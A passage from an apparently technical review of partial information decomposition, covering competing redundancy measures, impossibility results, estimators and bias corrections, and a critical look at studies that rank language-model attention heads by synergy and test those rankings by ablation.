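For the AND gate, this search finds a distribution in which the two inputs are always equal. When the output is 1, both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, both are 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. This preserves each input's joint distribution with the output, but because the inputs are equal, all 0.311 bits that each carries about the output count as redundant. The gate's real inputs are not copies of each other, and Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that BROJA overstates redundancy by inflating the correlation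 between sources.

The measure I_dep, by James and colleagues, stays closer to the data. It reduces to

Red = max(C₂, L).

C₂ is the co-information after removing any structure that involves all three variables at once. The researcher calculates it from the highest-entropy distribution that keeps the relationship within each pair of variables. L is the information the sources would share if the target were the only link between them. For the AND gate, C₂ is −0.189 and L is 0.082, so the redundancy is 0.082 bits.

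These measures always fall in the same order. The lower limit gives the least redundancy, followed by I_dep, BROJA, I_min and MMI, although neighbouring measures often tie. Van Santen and colleagues prove this by showing that I_dep, BROJA and MMI each equal the largest co-information within some set of distributions. A measure that holds less of the real data fixed allows a larger set, so its maximum can be higher.

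### Measures that allow negative parts

Another group of measures calculates information for each outcome and then averages over outcomes. The pointwise information, log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)], measures how much observing x changes the probability of the actual target value y. It is negative when the observation makes y less likely.

One measure in this group, SX, supposes that the observer learns only that at least one of the two readings is correct:

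pointwise redundancy = log₂[P(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / P(y)].

For exclusive-or, suppose both bits are 0, so the target is 0. The statement "the first bit is 0 or the second bit is 0" leaves three equally likely cases, and the target is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the target's true value therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives −0.585 bits. The other three input pairs give the same value, so the SX redundancy is −0.585 bits. The equations then give each bit 0.585 bits of unique information, although neither bit alone carries any information about the target.

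Supporters of SX interpret negative values as misinformation, meaning that the observation pointed the observer away from the truth. Two other pointwise measures, CCS and PM, give 0.10 and 0.56 bits of redundancy for the AND gate. The PM value is more than the total information either input carries about the output, so each unique part is −0.25 bits. Negative values make pointwise measures hard to use for deciding whether two neurons hold copies, because a part no longer corresponds to an amount of information that someone could read out.

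### Cases that separate the measures

The pair of independent bits is most useful alongside a second case with the same totals, in which the sources share one bit and each also holds a private bit. The target consists of the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the two private bits. In both cases, each source carries one bit about the target and the two together carry two bits, so C is zero. But the natural decomposition is one unique bit per source in the first case, and one redundant bit and one synergistic bit in the second.

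No rule that uses only I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ can tell these cases apart. The lower limit gives zero redundancy in both cases, which is wrong for the second. MMI gives one bit in both, which is wrong for the first. I_dep and BROJA give the natural answer for both.

The table compares the redundancy, in bits, under each measure. The last column is for two neurons that encode the same bit, each with an independent 10% chance of error.

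| Measure | Exclusive-or | AND | Pair of independent bits | Shared bit plus exclusive-or | Two noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| I_dep | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| BROJA | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| I_min | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| MMI | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| SX | −0.58 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

MMI is popular because it is easy to calculate, but it can indicate interactions where there are none. Van Santen and colleagues simulated about 600 random models in which a yes-or-no target depended on a weighted sum of two inputs, with no interaction term. MMI synergy was noticeable in 86% of the models. In 46%, it was noticeable even though C showed no net synergy, so all of it was overlap.

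The problem is worse when a researcher compares one component with all the others merged into a single source. If the merged source carries at least as much information about the target as the component does, MMI always gives the component zero unique information and counts everything the component adds as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues point to a study of symptom networks that used MMI in this way and found unique information at or near zero for every connection. A similar result for a neuron compared with the rest of its layer would not show that the neuron is redundant.

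### A duplicated neuron and a second measurement

Suppose the target is a random bit, and two neurons each encode it with a 10% error rate. Each neuron carries 0.531 bits of information about the target. In one network, the second neuron copies the first, including its errors. In another, the two neurons' errors are independent. A real network has no random noise of this kind, but interference from other features could have the same effect. Two neurons that receive the same interference make the same errors.

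The copied neuron adds no information, so I₁₂ and C are both 0.531 bits. The independent neuron agrees with the first 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in only about 1% of cases. I₁₂ therefore rises to 0.742 bits, and C falls to 0.320 bits.

BROJA assigns 0.531 bits of redundancy and no unique information in both networks, because its values for these depend only on how each neuron relates to the target, and those relationships are identical. Only the synergy differs, at 0 for the copy and 0.211 bits for the independent neuron. I_dep instead gives the independent neurons 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits of unique information each and no synergy.

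BROJA assigns a source zero unique information when the other source would be at least as useful for any decision about the target. Two neurons with the same error rate are equally useful, so BROJA gives neither any unique information. This doesn't prove that one neuron duplicates the other, and in the second network neither neuron does.

A better test is how much the second neuron adds once the observer knows the first:

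I₁₂ − I₁ = Un₂ + Syn.

The second neuron adds 0 bits of information beyond the first if it is a duplicate and 0.211 bits if it is an independent measurement, whichever PID measure the researcher prefers. Ablating it would remove the same amount of information, even if someone refits the readout.

The test needs to run in both directions. If the second neuron copies the first but flips 20% of the readings, it carries only 0.173 bits and adds nothing to the first, but the first adds 0.358 bits to the second.

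### Three or more sources

With three sources, some information may be available either from the first source alone or from the second and third together. Williams and Beer gave each such possibility its own part of the decomposition, identified by the smallest groups of sources that provide the information. In the earlier example from Gutknecht and colleagues, any two of the three sources reveal the target but no single source provides any information about it, so the information belongs to the part for "any two".

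The parts form a lattice, an ordering in which information that is available in more ways sits lower. Once a researcher has defined redundancy for every collection of groups, the parts follow from the bottom up:

part = redundancy of the collection − sum of all parts below it.

The number of free values grows very quickly with the number of sources. Three sources have 18 parts and seven equations, which leaves 11 free values. Four sources have 166 parts and 15 equations, which leaves 151. Five sources have 7,579 parts. I_min, MMI and the pointwise measures provide a full decomposition for more than two sources, but BROJA and I_dep don't.

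There is also a more basic problem, which Rauh and colleagues discovered and Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) state under weaker assumptions in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*. They prove that with three or more sources, no measure can meet all of these requirements:

- No part is negative.
- Two independent sources share no information about a target that is simply the pair of them.
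- Relabelling the values of a source or the target changes nothing.

The proof uses two independent random bits, a third source that is their exclusive-or, and a target that consists of all three. Each source carries one bit about the target, but the target contains only two bits. If no part is negative, the three one-bit amounts must overlap to fit into two bits, so at least one pair of sources must share information. But any two of the sources are independent and together determine the third. The target is therefore a relabelled version of any pair, and by the other two requirements no pair shares any information.

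Researchers have to give up one requirement. I_min and MMI do not meet the second, and CCS allows negative parts. Liardi and colleagues suggest that dropping the third could also be reasonable, since the redundancy could then depend on what the target is made of. None of the 19 measures they review drops the third requirement.

Another incompatibility arises with only two sources. Ordinary mutual information satisfies a chain rule, in which the information about a pair of targets equals the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known. Matthias and colleagues prove that redundancy can't satisfy this rule if the parts are nonnegative and the order of the targets doesn't matter. Liardi and colleagues independently prove a closely related result.

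The counterexample again has two independent bits as sources, and its target consists of the first bit and the exclusive-or of both. If we start with the first bit, the redundancy about it is zero because the second source carries no information about it. Once the first bit is known, the first source adds no information about the exclusive-or, so the total redundancy is zero. If we start with the exclusive-or, the redundancy about it is also zero because neither source alone carries any information about it. But once the exclusive-or is known, either source determines the first bit, so the total redundancy is one bit. Because the total depends on the order, researchers can't generally add up redundancy feature by feature to get the redundancy about all the features together.

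*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that with more than three sources, no decomposition based on the lattice can be consistent for every subset of them. The problem lies in the lattice itself, so a better formula for redundancy would not solve it.

### What survives

The limits for two sources still apply when each source is a group of components, so a researcher can compare two neurons or two groups without choosing values for all 18 or 166 parts. But merging components can hide redundancy. Suppose the first source holds bits a and b, the second holds a, the third holds c, and the target consists of a and the exclusive-or of b and c. The first two sources have a co-information of 1 bit, so they are definitely redundant. If the second and third sources are merged, their co-information with the first is zero, because one bit of synergy cancels the bit of redundancy.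 Testing several groupings would reveal the hidden redundancy.

It is also unsafe to assume the lowest possible redundancy everywhere. Van Santen and colleagues tested whether a single nonnegative decomposition could have zero overlap in every comparison between one source and a group of others. No such decomposition existed for 21% to 79% of random three-source distributions, depending on how they generated the distributions, and for 51% to 100% of four-source ones.

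For two sources, under every nonnegative measure, there are at least C bits of redundancy if C is positive and at least −C bits of synergy if C is negative. The source that carries more information also has at least |I₁ − I₂| bits of unique information. Any more specific claim depends on the measure, so a study should report C and both limits alongside the value from its chosen measure. If the limits are far apart, as they are for the AND gate, the data don't determine how much redundancy there is.

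Agreement between measures is weak support for a result, because every PID gives the same difference between redundancy and synergy and so must agree on which is larger. BROJA, I_min and MMI also give identical answers when all the variables are jointly normal and the target is a single number.

For two neurons, I_dep is probably the best single measure in the table. It is the only one that both distinguishes the pair of independent bits from the shared bit plus exclusive-or and assigns different unique information to a duplicate and a second measurement. It still depends on a hypothetical distribution, and all these calculations assume exact probabilities, which a researcher has to estimate from samples of real activations.

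### Why a decomposition does not measure compression

PID divides information about a chosen target among chosen sources, but it doesn't count how many features those sources represent. Suppose two neurons both have the activation 4A + 2B + C′, where A, B and C′ are independent features that are each 0 or 1. A decoder can recover all three features from either neuron, so the pair represents three features in two dimensions. For target A, every nonnegative PID gives one bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information, the same result as for two neurons that encode only A.

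Making all three two-valued features the target gives three bits of redundancy, but a single feature with eight equally likely values would give the same result. All the measures that Liardi and colleagues review ignore how the values are labelled, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

The decomposition can also change even if the compression stays the same. Suppose one neuron holds a feature and another is always zero, so all the information about the feature is unique to the first neuron. Rotating the two activations by 45 degrees gives both neurons the same scaled copy of the feature. All the information is then redundant, although the layer still represents one feature in two dimensions.

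## Estimating the decomposition from activations

The examples in the last section used known probabilities. For a real network, a researcher has to estimate I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ from a table of recordings, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

### Choosing the sources and the target

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies PID to 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One source is the average of the vectors that represent the image, and the other is the average of those that represent the text. The target is the model's own choice among two to four options, so the results describe what determines the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. To measure the effect of one source alone, the paper replaces the other source's vectors with random noise that has the same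 mean and spread in each dimension.

Because of this replacement, the result partly reflects an intervention on the model's input. In any joint distribution, the answer probabilities given the image alone are an average over the questions that accompany it. A model that receives noise instead of a question need not produce that average, so the estimated I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ may not belong to any single joint distribution.

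### Why noise and bins change the answer

A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it processes the same input. Suppose a researcher records a neuron on 1,000 sentences, half of them true, and its activation differs slightly for every sentence. The exact activation then identifies the sentence, so it appears to carry one bit about truth, even if the neuron is unrelated to truth. Any two such neurons would look perfectly redundant with respect to truth.

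If the target is also continuous, the information can be infinite, because an exact value has infinitely many digits. Suppose a later neuron copies an earlier one whose activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dividing that range into 2^k equal bins gives an estimate of k bits, so the estimate depends only on the number of bins.

Adding noise makes the information finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. If the copied activation is normally distributed, the information is 3.3 bits when the noise has a tenth of the activation's standard deviation and 6.6 bits when it has a hundredth.

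The noise can also change the balance between the parts. Suppose a later neuron sums the activations of two independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, and the researcher adds independent noise to all three. With a noise variance of 0.01, BROJA gives 0.49 bits of redundancy and 2.55 bits of synergy. Reducing the noise variance to 0.0001 in the same network barely changes the redundancy, to 0.50 bits, but raises the synergy to 5.85 bits.

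Wide bins can hide features in a similar way. For the last section's neuron with activation 4A + 2B + C′, two bins are enough to recover A, but recovering C′ takes narrower bins. Because results depend on the noise level or bin width, a study should report them for several values. One reasonable starting point is the largest amount of noise that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged.

Some estimators add noise implicitly. In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) add a small constant to every variance when the target is an exact function of the sources, which changes the covariance matrix in the same way as independent noise. They warn that the result then depends on the units, so doubling one neuron's activations can change it.

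### Estimators for two sources

When the variables have few possible values, a researcher can count how often each combination occurs and calculate the BROJA decomposition by convex optimisation, with a solver such as BROJA-2PID or CVX. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Two neurons with ten bins each and a yes-or-no target give 200 combinations, but two groups of five such neurons give 20 billion.

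BATCH replaces the table of counts with neural networks. It trains them on small batches and rescales their output to preserve each source's relationship with the target. The sources can be high-dimensional and continuous, but the target must take a finite number of values.

*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested BATCH on artificial data with known answers. When the data contained 0.56 of synergy and nothing else, BATCH estimated 0.15 of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy. The paper's own method, Flow-PID, estimated 0.30 of synergy and 0.12 of redundancy.

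Flow-PID uses normalising flows, which are neural networks that compute invertible functions. It trains a separate flow for each source and for the target so that together they become approximately jointly normal (Gaussian), then calculates BROJA from the covariances. Applying an invertible function to each variable separately loses no information, so it leaves the decomposition unchanged. On continuous data with sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, Flow-PID estimated a redundancy of 4.34 (true value 5.71) and a synergy of 0.25 (true value 0.57). Fitting a Gaussian directly to the same data gave a redundancy of 1.48 and assigned the unique information to the wrong source. Flow-PID's guarantee doesn't cover a yes-or-no target, because no invertible function can make it normal.

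For Gaussian variables, Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replaced the search with a formula. It compares how much uncertainty about the target remains after observing each source. For a suitable set of target directions, let λᵢ be the variance that remains in direction i after observing the second source, divided by the variance that remains after observing the first. Then

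Un₁ = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λᵢ)

Un₂ = ½ Σ max(0, −log₂ λᵢ).

Suppose the first source leaves variances of 0.25 and 1 in two directions, and the second leaves 0.5 in both. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so each source has half a bit of unique information. A single-number target has only one ratio, so at least one source must have no unique information. Finding zero unique information in that case is therefore not evidence that a neuron is redundant.

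The formula is also much faster than the gradient-based method of Zhao and colleagues. On brain recordings with thousands of dimensions, one calculation took 0.92 seconds with the formula and about 44 minutes with their method.

### Many sources without the full lattice

Lyu and colleagues provide Gaussian formulas for more than two sources. They compare the real sources with hypothetical ones that have the same relationship to the target but are otherwise independent of each other. This gives each source's unique information relative to all the others, and the total synergy. Computing both took less than a second for 300 sources. Splitting the synergy by the number of sources it requires took longer than the 1,000-second limit at 15 sources. The resulting terms can also be negative, and the method doesn't define redundancy for more than two sources.

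It also gives different results from BROJA. For two neurons that each hold the target plus independent noise, it gave 0.14 nats of redundancy, about 0.2 nats of unique information for each neuron and no synergy. BROJA gave 0.33 nats of redundancy, almost no unique information and 0.19 nats of synergy.

SX, the measure based on knowing that at least one reading is correct, has an estimator that uses nearest neighbours instead of bins. It works from recordings with similar values and doesn't assume a particular distribution. It can handle more than two sources, although the number of parts still grows very quickly with the number of sources. Wide sources are another problem. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that traditional estimators of mutual information, including those based on nearest neighbours, often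 fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

Another option is to calculate a summary instead of every part. The O-information of n variables is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all except Xᵢ)].

For two sources and a target, the O-information equals the co-information, and its sign means the same thing when there are more variables. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, point out that it gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. It also treats the target like any other variable.

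Gutknecht and colleagues use the name "Shannon invariants" for summaries that need only ordinary entropies and don't depend on a PID measure. Two of them are

r = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(all; Y)

v = Σ [I(all; Y) − I(all except Xᵢ; Y)] / I(all; Y).

The value r is the average number of sources that each provide a given bit on their own, and v is the average number whose loss alone would destroy it. Three copies of a bit give r = 3 and v = 0. If the target is the parity of three independent bits, r = 0 and v = 3. If any two of three sources reveal the target but none does so on its own, r and v are both 0.

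These values distinguish copied information from information that survives the loss of any one source without being copied. Ablating one source at a time often can't distinguish the two. For n sources, the values require only 2n + 1 mutual informations, but both depend on the information in all the sources together, which is the hardest quantity to estimate.

| Method | Suitable data | Sources | Cost | Main weaknesses |
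|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA-2PID, CVX | Few possible values | 2 | Grows with the number of combinations | Depends on the bins |
| BATCH | Wide sources, target with few values | 2 | Network training | Underestimated synergy in tests |
| Flow-PID | Continuous | 2 | Network training | Depends on the quality of the Gaussian fit |
| Gaussian BROJA formula | Jointly normal | 2, each of any width | About a second for thousands of dimensions | Misses some nonlinear relationships |
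| Multi-source Gaussian formulas | Jointly normal | Hundreds | Under a second for total synergy | No redundancy beyond two sources; some negative terms |
| Nearest neighbours for SX | Continuous, few dimensions | More than 2 | Grows with the number of parts | Poor in high dimensions; negative parts |
| O-information | Any with reliable entropies | Many | Under a second for 300 Gaussian sources | Gives only a balance; has no target |
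| Shannon invariants | Any with reliable mutual informations | Many | 2n + 1 mutual informations | Give only averages |

### Why a Gaussian fit can miss exclusive-or

A Gaussian estimator uses only variances and covariances. Suppose two independent neurons are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product, which is exclusive-or with different labels. The target has a covariance of zero with each neuron, and so do the neurons with each other. The Gaussian formula for the information between the sources and the target is

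I₁₂ = ½ log₂ [det Σ(sources) × det Σ(target) / det Σ(all)],

where det Σ is the determinant of a covariance matrix. All three determinants are 1, so the estimate is zero bits, although the true value is one bit. More data won't help, because the covariances really are zero.

Normalising flows can fail in the same way. Suppose the two neurons are independent normal variables, and the target is a third normal variable whose sign is set to match that of their product. Each neuron is then jointly normal with the target, so Flow-PID has nothing to correct. The covariances are still zero, and the method would miss the full one bit of synergy.

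Gaussian estimators can detect synergy that comes from cancelling noise, as when one neuron holds S + N and another holds N, but they may still miss other synergy.

One way to check the Gaussian estimate is to train a nonlinear classifier to predict the target from both sources. If the target has a finite set of values, its entropy minus the classifier's average log loss on new data can't exceed the true information the sources carry about the target, apart from sampling error. If this difference is clearly larger than the Gaussian estimate, the Gaussian fit has missed some of that information.

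### Why small samples produce synergy

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, illustrate the problem with two simulated neurons that have four equally likely values each and no relationship to a two-valued target. In a finite sample, some combinations occur more often with one target value by chance, so the neurons appear informative. A standard approximation for this bias, with K source values, T target values and N samples, is

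bias ≈ (K − 1)(T − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 100 samples, each neuron has four values and appears to carry about 0.02 bits. The pair has 16 values and appears to carry about 0.11 bits. The co-information is therefore about −0.065 bits, which looks like synergy. Co-information is subject to this bias even though it doesn't require choosing a PID measure.

Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias in synergy grows with the square of the number of bins per source, while the bias in redundancy grows at most linearly. In recordings of 6,209 pairs of neurons from mouse auditory cortex, with an average of 140 trials, the uncorrected estimates gave more synergy than redundancy, and the corrected estimates gave more redundancy than synergy.

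One recommended approach combines two corrections. The first shuffles the target values across trials to remove any real information, then subtracts the information still estimated from the shuffled data. For discrete data, the second repeats the analysis on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample. The two corrections tend to err in opposite directions. For Gaussian data, the second correction instead simulates new samples from the fitted distribution and measures how far the estimates from those samples exceed the fitted value.

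These corrections worked well in simulations with more than 4TR² samples for R bins per source, or more than 12d samples for Gaussian sources and targets with d dimensions each. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) used an older method that it described as heuristic. In the same simulations, that method left errors of up to 30% to 40% of the true joint information.

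Sheelo and colleagues show how large the bias can be in wide data. They analysed functional MRI recordings from eight people who each viewed 8,779 to 9,841 images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was a later visual area, hV4, in one hemisphere. Together, the three regions had 2,813 to 3,704 dimensions. The table gives averages in bits.

| | Left hV4 | Right hV4 |
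|---|---|---|
| Joint information, uncorrected | 242.2 | 240.7 |
| Joint information, corrected | 115.1 | 116.3 |
| Synergy, uncorrected | 73.4 | 72.2 |
| Synergy, corrected | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| Joint information in shuffled data, uncorrected | 127.2 | 124.6 |

The shuffled data should have contained no information, but the uncorrected estimate was about 125 bits, with synergy the largest part. After the correction, every part of the estimate was within about one bit of zero on average.

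That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction itself relies partly on shuffling. Using only the shuffle-based correction for the non-synergistic information brought the averages even closer to zero, within 0.11 bits, but reshuffling shuffled data should reproduce their bias almost exactly. It is less clear whether the correction is accurate when real information is present. The study had only 2.7 to 3.4 images per dimension, fewer than the four that Lorenz and colleagues' rule implies. Sheelo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction still needs validation at these sizes.

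### What neural estimates need in high dimensions

A researcher can also estimate I₁, I₂ and I₁₂ separately, then use them to calculate the co-information and the limits on redundancy. Neural estimators obtain each estimate by training a network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of source and target values from mismatched ones.

Abdelaleem and colleagues found that this can work with surprisingly few samples if the variables are related through only a few underlying dimensions. The critic must be flexible enough to represent those dimensions, and the samples must be numerous enough to cover them. In one test, two 500-dimensional variables shared four bits through ten underlying dimensions, and 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100 underlying dimensions, the estimate recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples.

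They stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and report the training estimate from that point. They then repeat the analysis on smaller subsets of the data and extrapolate to an infinite sample. If the estimates don't follow a roughly straight line, they report that the estimation failed instead of giving a number.

A neural estimator can also create false redundancy. Estimates from InfoNCE, a common choice, can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128. Suppose two sources each carry 5 bits about different parts of a target, so the true joint information is 10 bits and the co-information is zero. If the estimate for the pair is 7 bits, the estimated co-information is 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 bits, which would normally be clear evidence of redundancy.

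### Checking an estimate

Before interpreting a result, a researcher can run the whole analysis, including any binning or dimension reduction, through four checks.

1. **Known gates in noise.** Write artificial bits along random directions in a space as wide as the real layer, and add noise with a similar covariance. The tests should include exact copies, independent noisy readings, exclusive-or and unrelated bits. Two independent readings with a 10% error rate, for example, should reproduce the values in the last section.
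2. **Shuffled targets.** Shuffle the target values across inputs while keeping the sources paired. Every corrected part should be close to zero. If many recordings come from the same text, shuffle whole texts, because neighbouring tokens are not independent samples.
3. **Growing samples.** Repeat the analysis on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the corrected estimate keeps moving in one direction, the sample is too small. The spread across non-overlapping subsets gives an error bar. Resampling with replacement is less suitable, since duplicate recordings can look like real structure.
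4. **Opposite measures.** Calculate redundancy at its lower limit, max(0, C), and at its upper limit, which is MMI.

The error bar and the range between the limits measure different kinds of uncertainty. More samples would make both limits more precise but not bring them closer together.

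## Checking information measures against interventions

Even a perfectly estimated decomposition describes only recorded activity. It doesn't show that the network can do without a component labelled redundant, or that losing a synergistic one will do more harm. The five small codes gave reason to doubt such inferences, because when there were two copies of one bit, the damage depended on how the readout used them. Several studies have checked such labels by ablating the components.

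### The synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave language models six kinds of prompt, from grammar corrections to requests for stories, and had them generate 100 tokens in response to each. They measured the length of each attention head's output vector at every token, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts, they measured the experts instead.

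They analysed these series with integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to systems that change over time. Let X₁ and X₂ be the output sizes of two heads at one token, and X₁′ and X₂′ their sizes at the next. The method splits up

I(X₁, X₂; X₁′, X₂′),

the information that the two current sizes carry about the two next ones. At each of the two tokens, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 parts. The researchers used only two of them. Their measure of redundancy was the information that is redundant at both tokens, and their measure of synergy was the information that is synergistic at both.

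They calculated these values for every pair of heads, then averaged them for each head over all the pairs that included it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and among DeepSeek's experts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core, after a similar pattern Luppi and colleagues found in the human brain. The transformer architecture alone doesn't produce this core, because in Pythia-1B the ranks had no clear relation to depth early in training, and the peak in the middle layers formed gradually.

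### Ablating, disturbing and training the core

The researchers first switched off heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions. They gave both models the text that the intact model had generated, so early mistakes could not accumulate. In all four models tested, switching off heads in this order changed the predictions more than doing so in random orders.

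They then added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less when it was in a random quarter, and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Across five runs of each, the synergistic half beat a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the more redundant half by 5.0. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which could use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning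 encourages generalisation, which depends on the synergistic core.

Their case rests on these results agreeing with a prediction from theory. Synergistic information is lost if any one of its sources fails, whereas redundant information survives in the other sources. They also suggest that models in earlier studies lost little performance when researchers removed middle layers because the tests didn't require the models to integrate much information.

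Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar relation between rank and damage in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They also calculated synergy and redundancy from the sizes of head outputs, using ten grade-school maths problems, and scored each head by subtracting its average redundancy from its average synergy. High scores clustered in the interior layers of five models, though in the 4-billion and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 the cluster began well before the middle. They then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, except in its first and last layers. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the most synergistic heads and slowest when they started with the most redundant. The ranking therefore predicts damage, but it is much less clear that synergy is the reason.

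### What the ranking measures

The size of a head's output is a poor measure of its content. If a head writes a vector in one direction for true statements and a vector of the same length in the opposite direction for false ones, the recorded series of output sizes contains no information about truth. Two heads with unrelated functions would look redundant if both produced larger outputs at the ends of sentences. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that output size is a simplification.

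The target is also unusual because it is the pair's own output sizes at the next token, rather than a feature of the input or the answer to a problem. A head could be essential to the answer even if its output size predicts nothing one token later. Most communication from early heads to late ones happens while the network processes a single token, and a lag of one token doesn't measure that directly.

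The choice of redundancy measure adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues used MMI, which gives the largest synergy that the data allow. The methods section of the synergistic-core study gives I_min as the measure, but one of the study's authors wrote in a later paper that it had used MMI.

In the time-lagged version, MMI can report synergy between heads that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each head's output size carries a bits about its own next size and nothing about the other head's. The natural description is that each head has a bits of unique information. Zhang and colleagues' formula starts from a shared amount for each combination of sources and targets, which is the smallest mutual information between any listed source and any listed target:

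| Source | Either head's next size | Head 1's next size | Head 2's next size | Both next sizes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Head 1 | 0 | a | 0 | a |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | a | a |
| Both heads together | a | a | a | 2a |

The synergistic part at the second token is the last entry in each row minus the two middle entries, plus the first. For the four rows, this is a, 0, 0 and a. Applying the same formula to these four values gives the part that is also synergistic at the first token, which is a − 0 − 0 + a = 2a.

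The two heads share a total of only 2a bits with their future, so the measure counts all of it as synergy and none as redundancy. (The other 14 parts sum to zero because some are negative.) A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its output size changes slowly and independently of the other heads. The middle-layer core might partly reflect where such heads are.

To measure how much this matters, a researcher could pair one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. This keeps each head's own pattern over time but removes any joint processing of the same text. If the middle layers still looked synergistic, their apparent synergy would not be evidence that their heads combine information.

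### Other reasons why these heads might matter

The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so ablating them first concentrates the damage there, while a random order spreads it over the whole network. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared equal numbers of heads but report no matching by layer. Zhang and colleagues also skipped whole layers, and found that skipping a middle layer disturbed later computation the most. Ablating middle-layer heads chosen without any information theory might therefore have done as much damage. The training experiment likewise needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The heads could also differ in how much they write into the residual stream, which a size-matched control like Kousar and Zia's would help rule out.

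Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disturbed the most redundant quarter of the heads together and found the smallest loss. This is unexpected if those heads hold copies of something the model needs, because losing all of them should do a lot of damage. Independent noise can partly cancel out across copies, which might explain the result, but Zhang and colleagues removed heads outright, and the most redundant ones still mattered least. Either further copies survived elsewhere, or the model had little need for what these heads supplied, in which case "redundant" would only mean unimportant.

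### Earlier evidence from small networks

Small networks avoid the problem of depth. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some learned to copy the first of two input bits, and others learned exclusive-or. The researchers calculated the synergy of each pair of neurons in a layer, with the whole next layer as the target, then averaged over each neuron's pairs to give it a score. They removed neurons from every layer in order of this score, so the order of removal did not favour a particular depth.

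Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in the exclusive-or networks. Training with dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. Copying networks trained with heavy dropout kept working until they had lost more than half their neurons, but the exclusive-or networks still failed quickly when they lost their synergistic neurons. This difference between the tasks is better evidence for the synergy measure than the damage alone, because only exclusive-or requires the network to combine its inputs.

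Proca and colleagues leave three explanations open. Synergistic neurons may encode more information in total, the task may need the particular information they encode, or their information may be easier to disrupt. The first is a serious rival. Under MMI, the synergy of a pair is

Syn = I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂),

so a neuron that is never active has zero synergy with every other neuron, and removing it does nothing. Even a few such neurons would make the least synergistic group look safe to remove, whatever the role of synergy in the others. Comparing only neurons that carry equal amounts of information about the next layer would remove this advantage.

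### Controls that would decide

Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend the general approach in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study and the work on small networks. The two argue that researchers use "synergy" for several things, from interactions between heads to gains from teamwork, and that without a formal definition nobody can compare or refute these claims. PID provides one, and even where a full calculation is impossible, it specifies what simpler tests are measuring. This is a good argument for the vocabulary, whether or not any particular score is sound.

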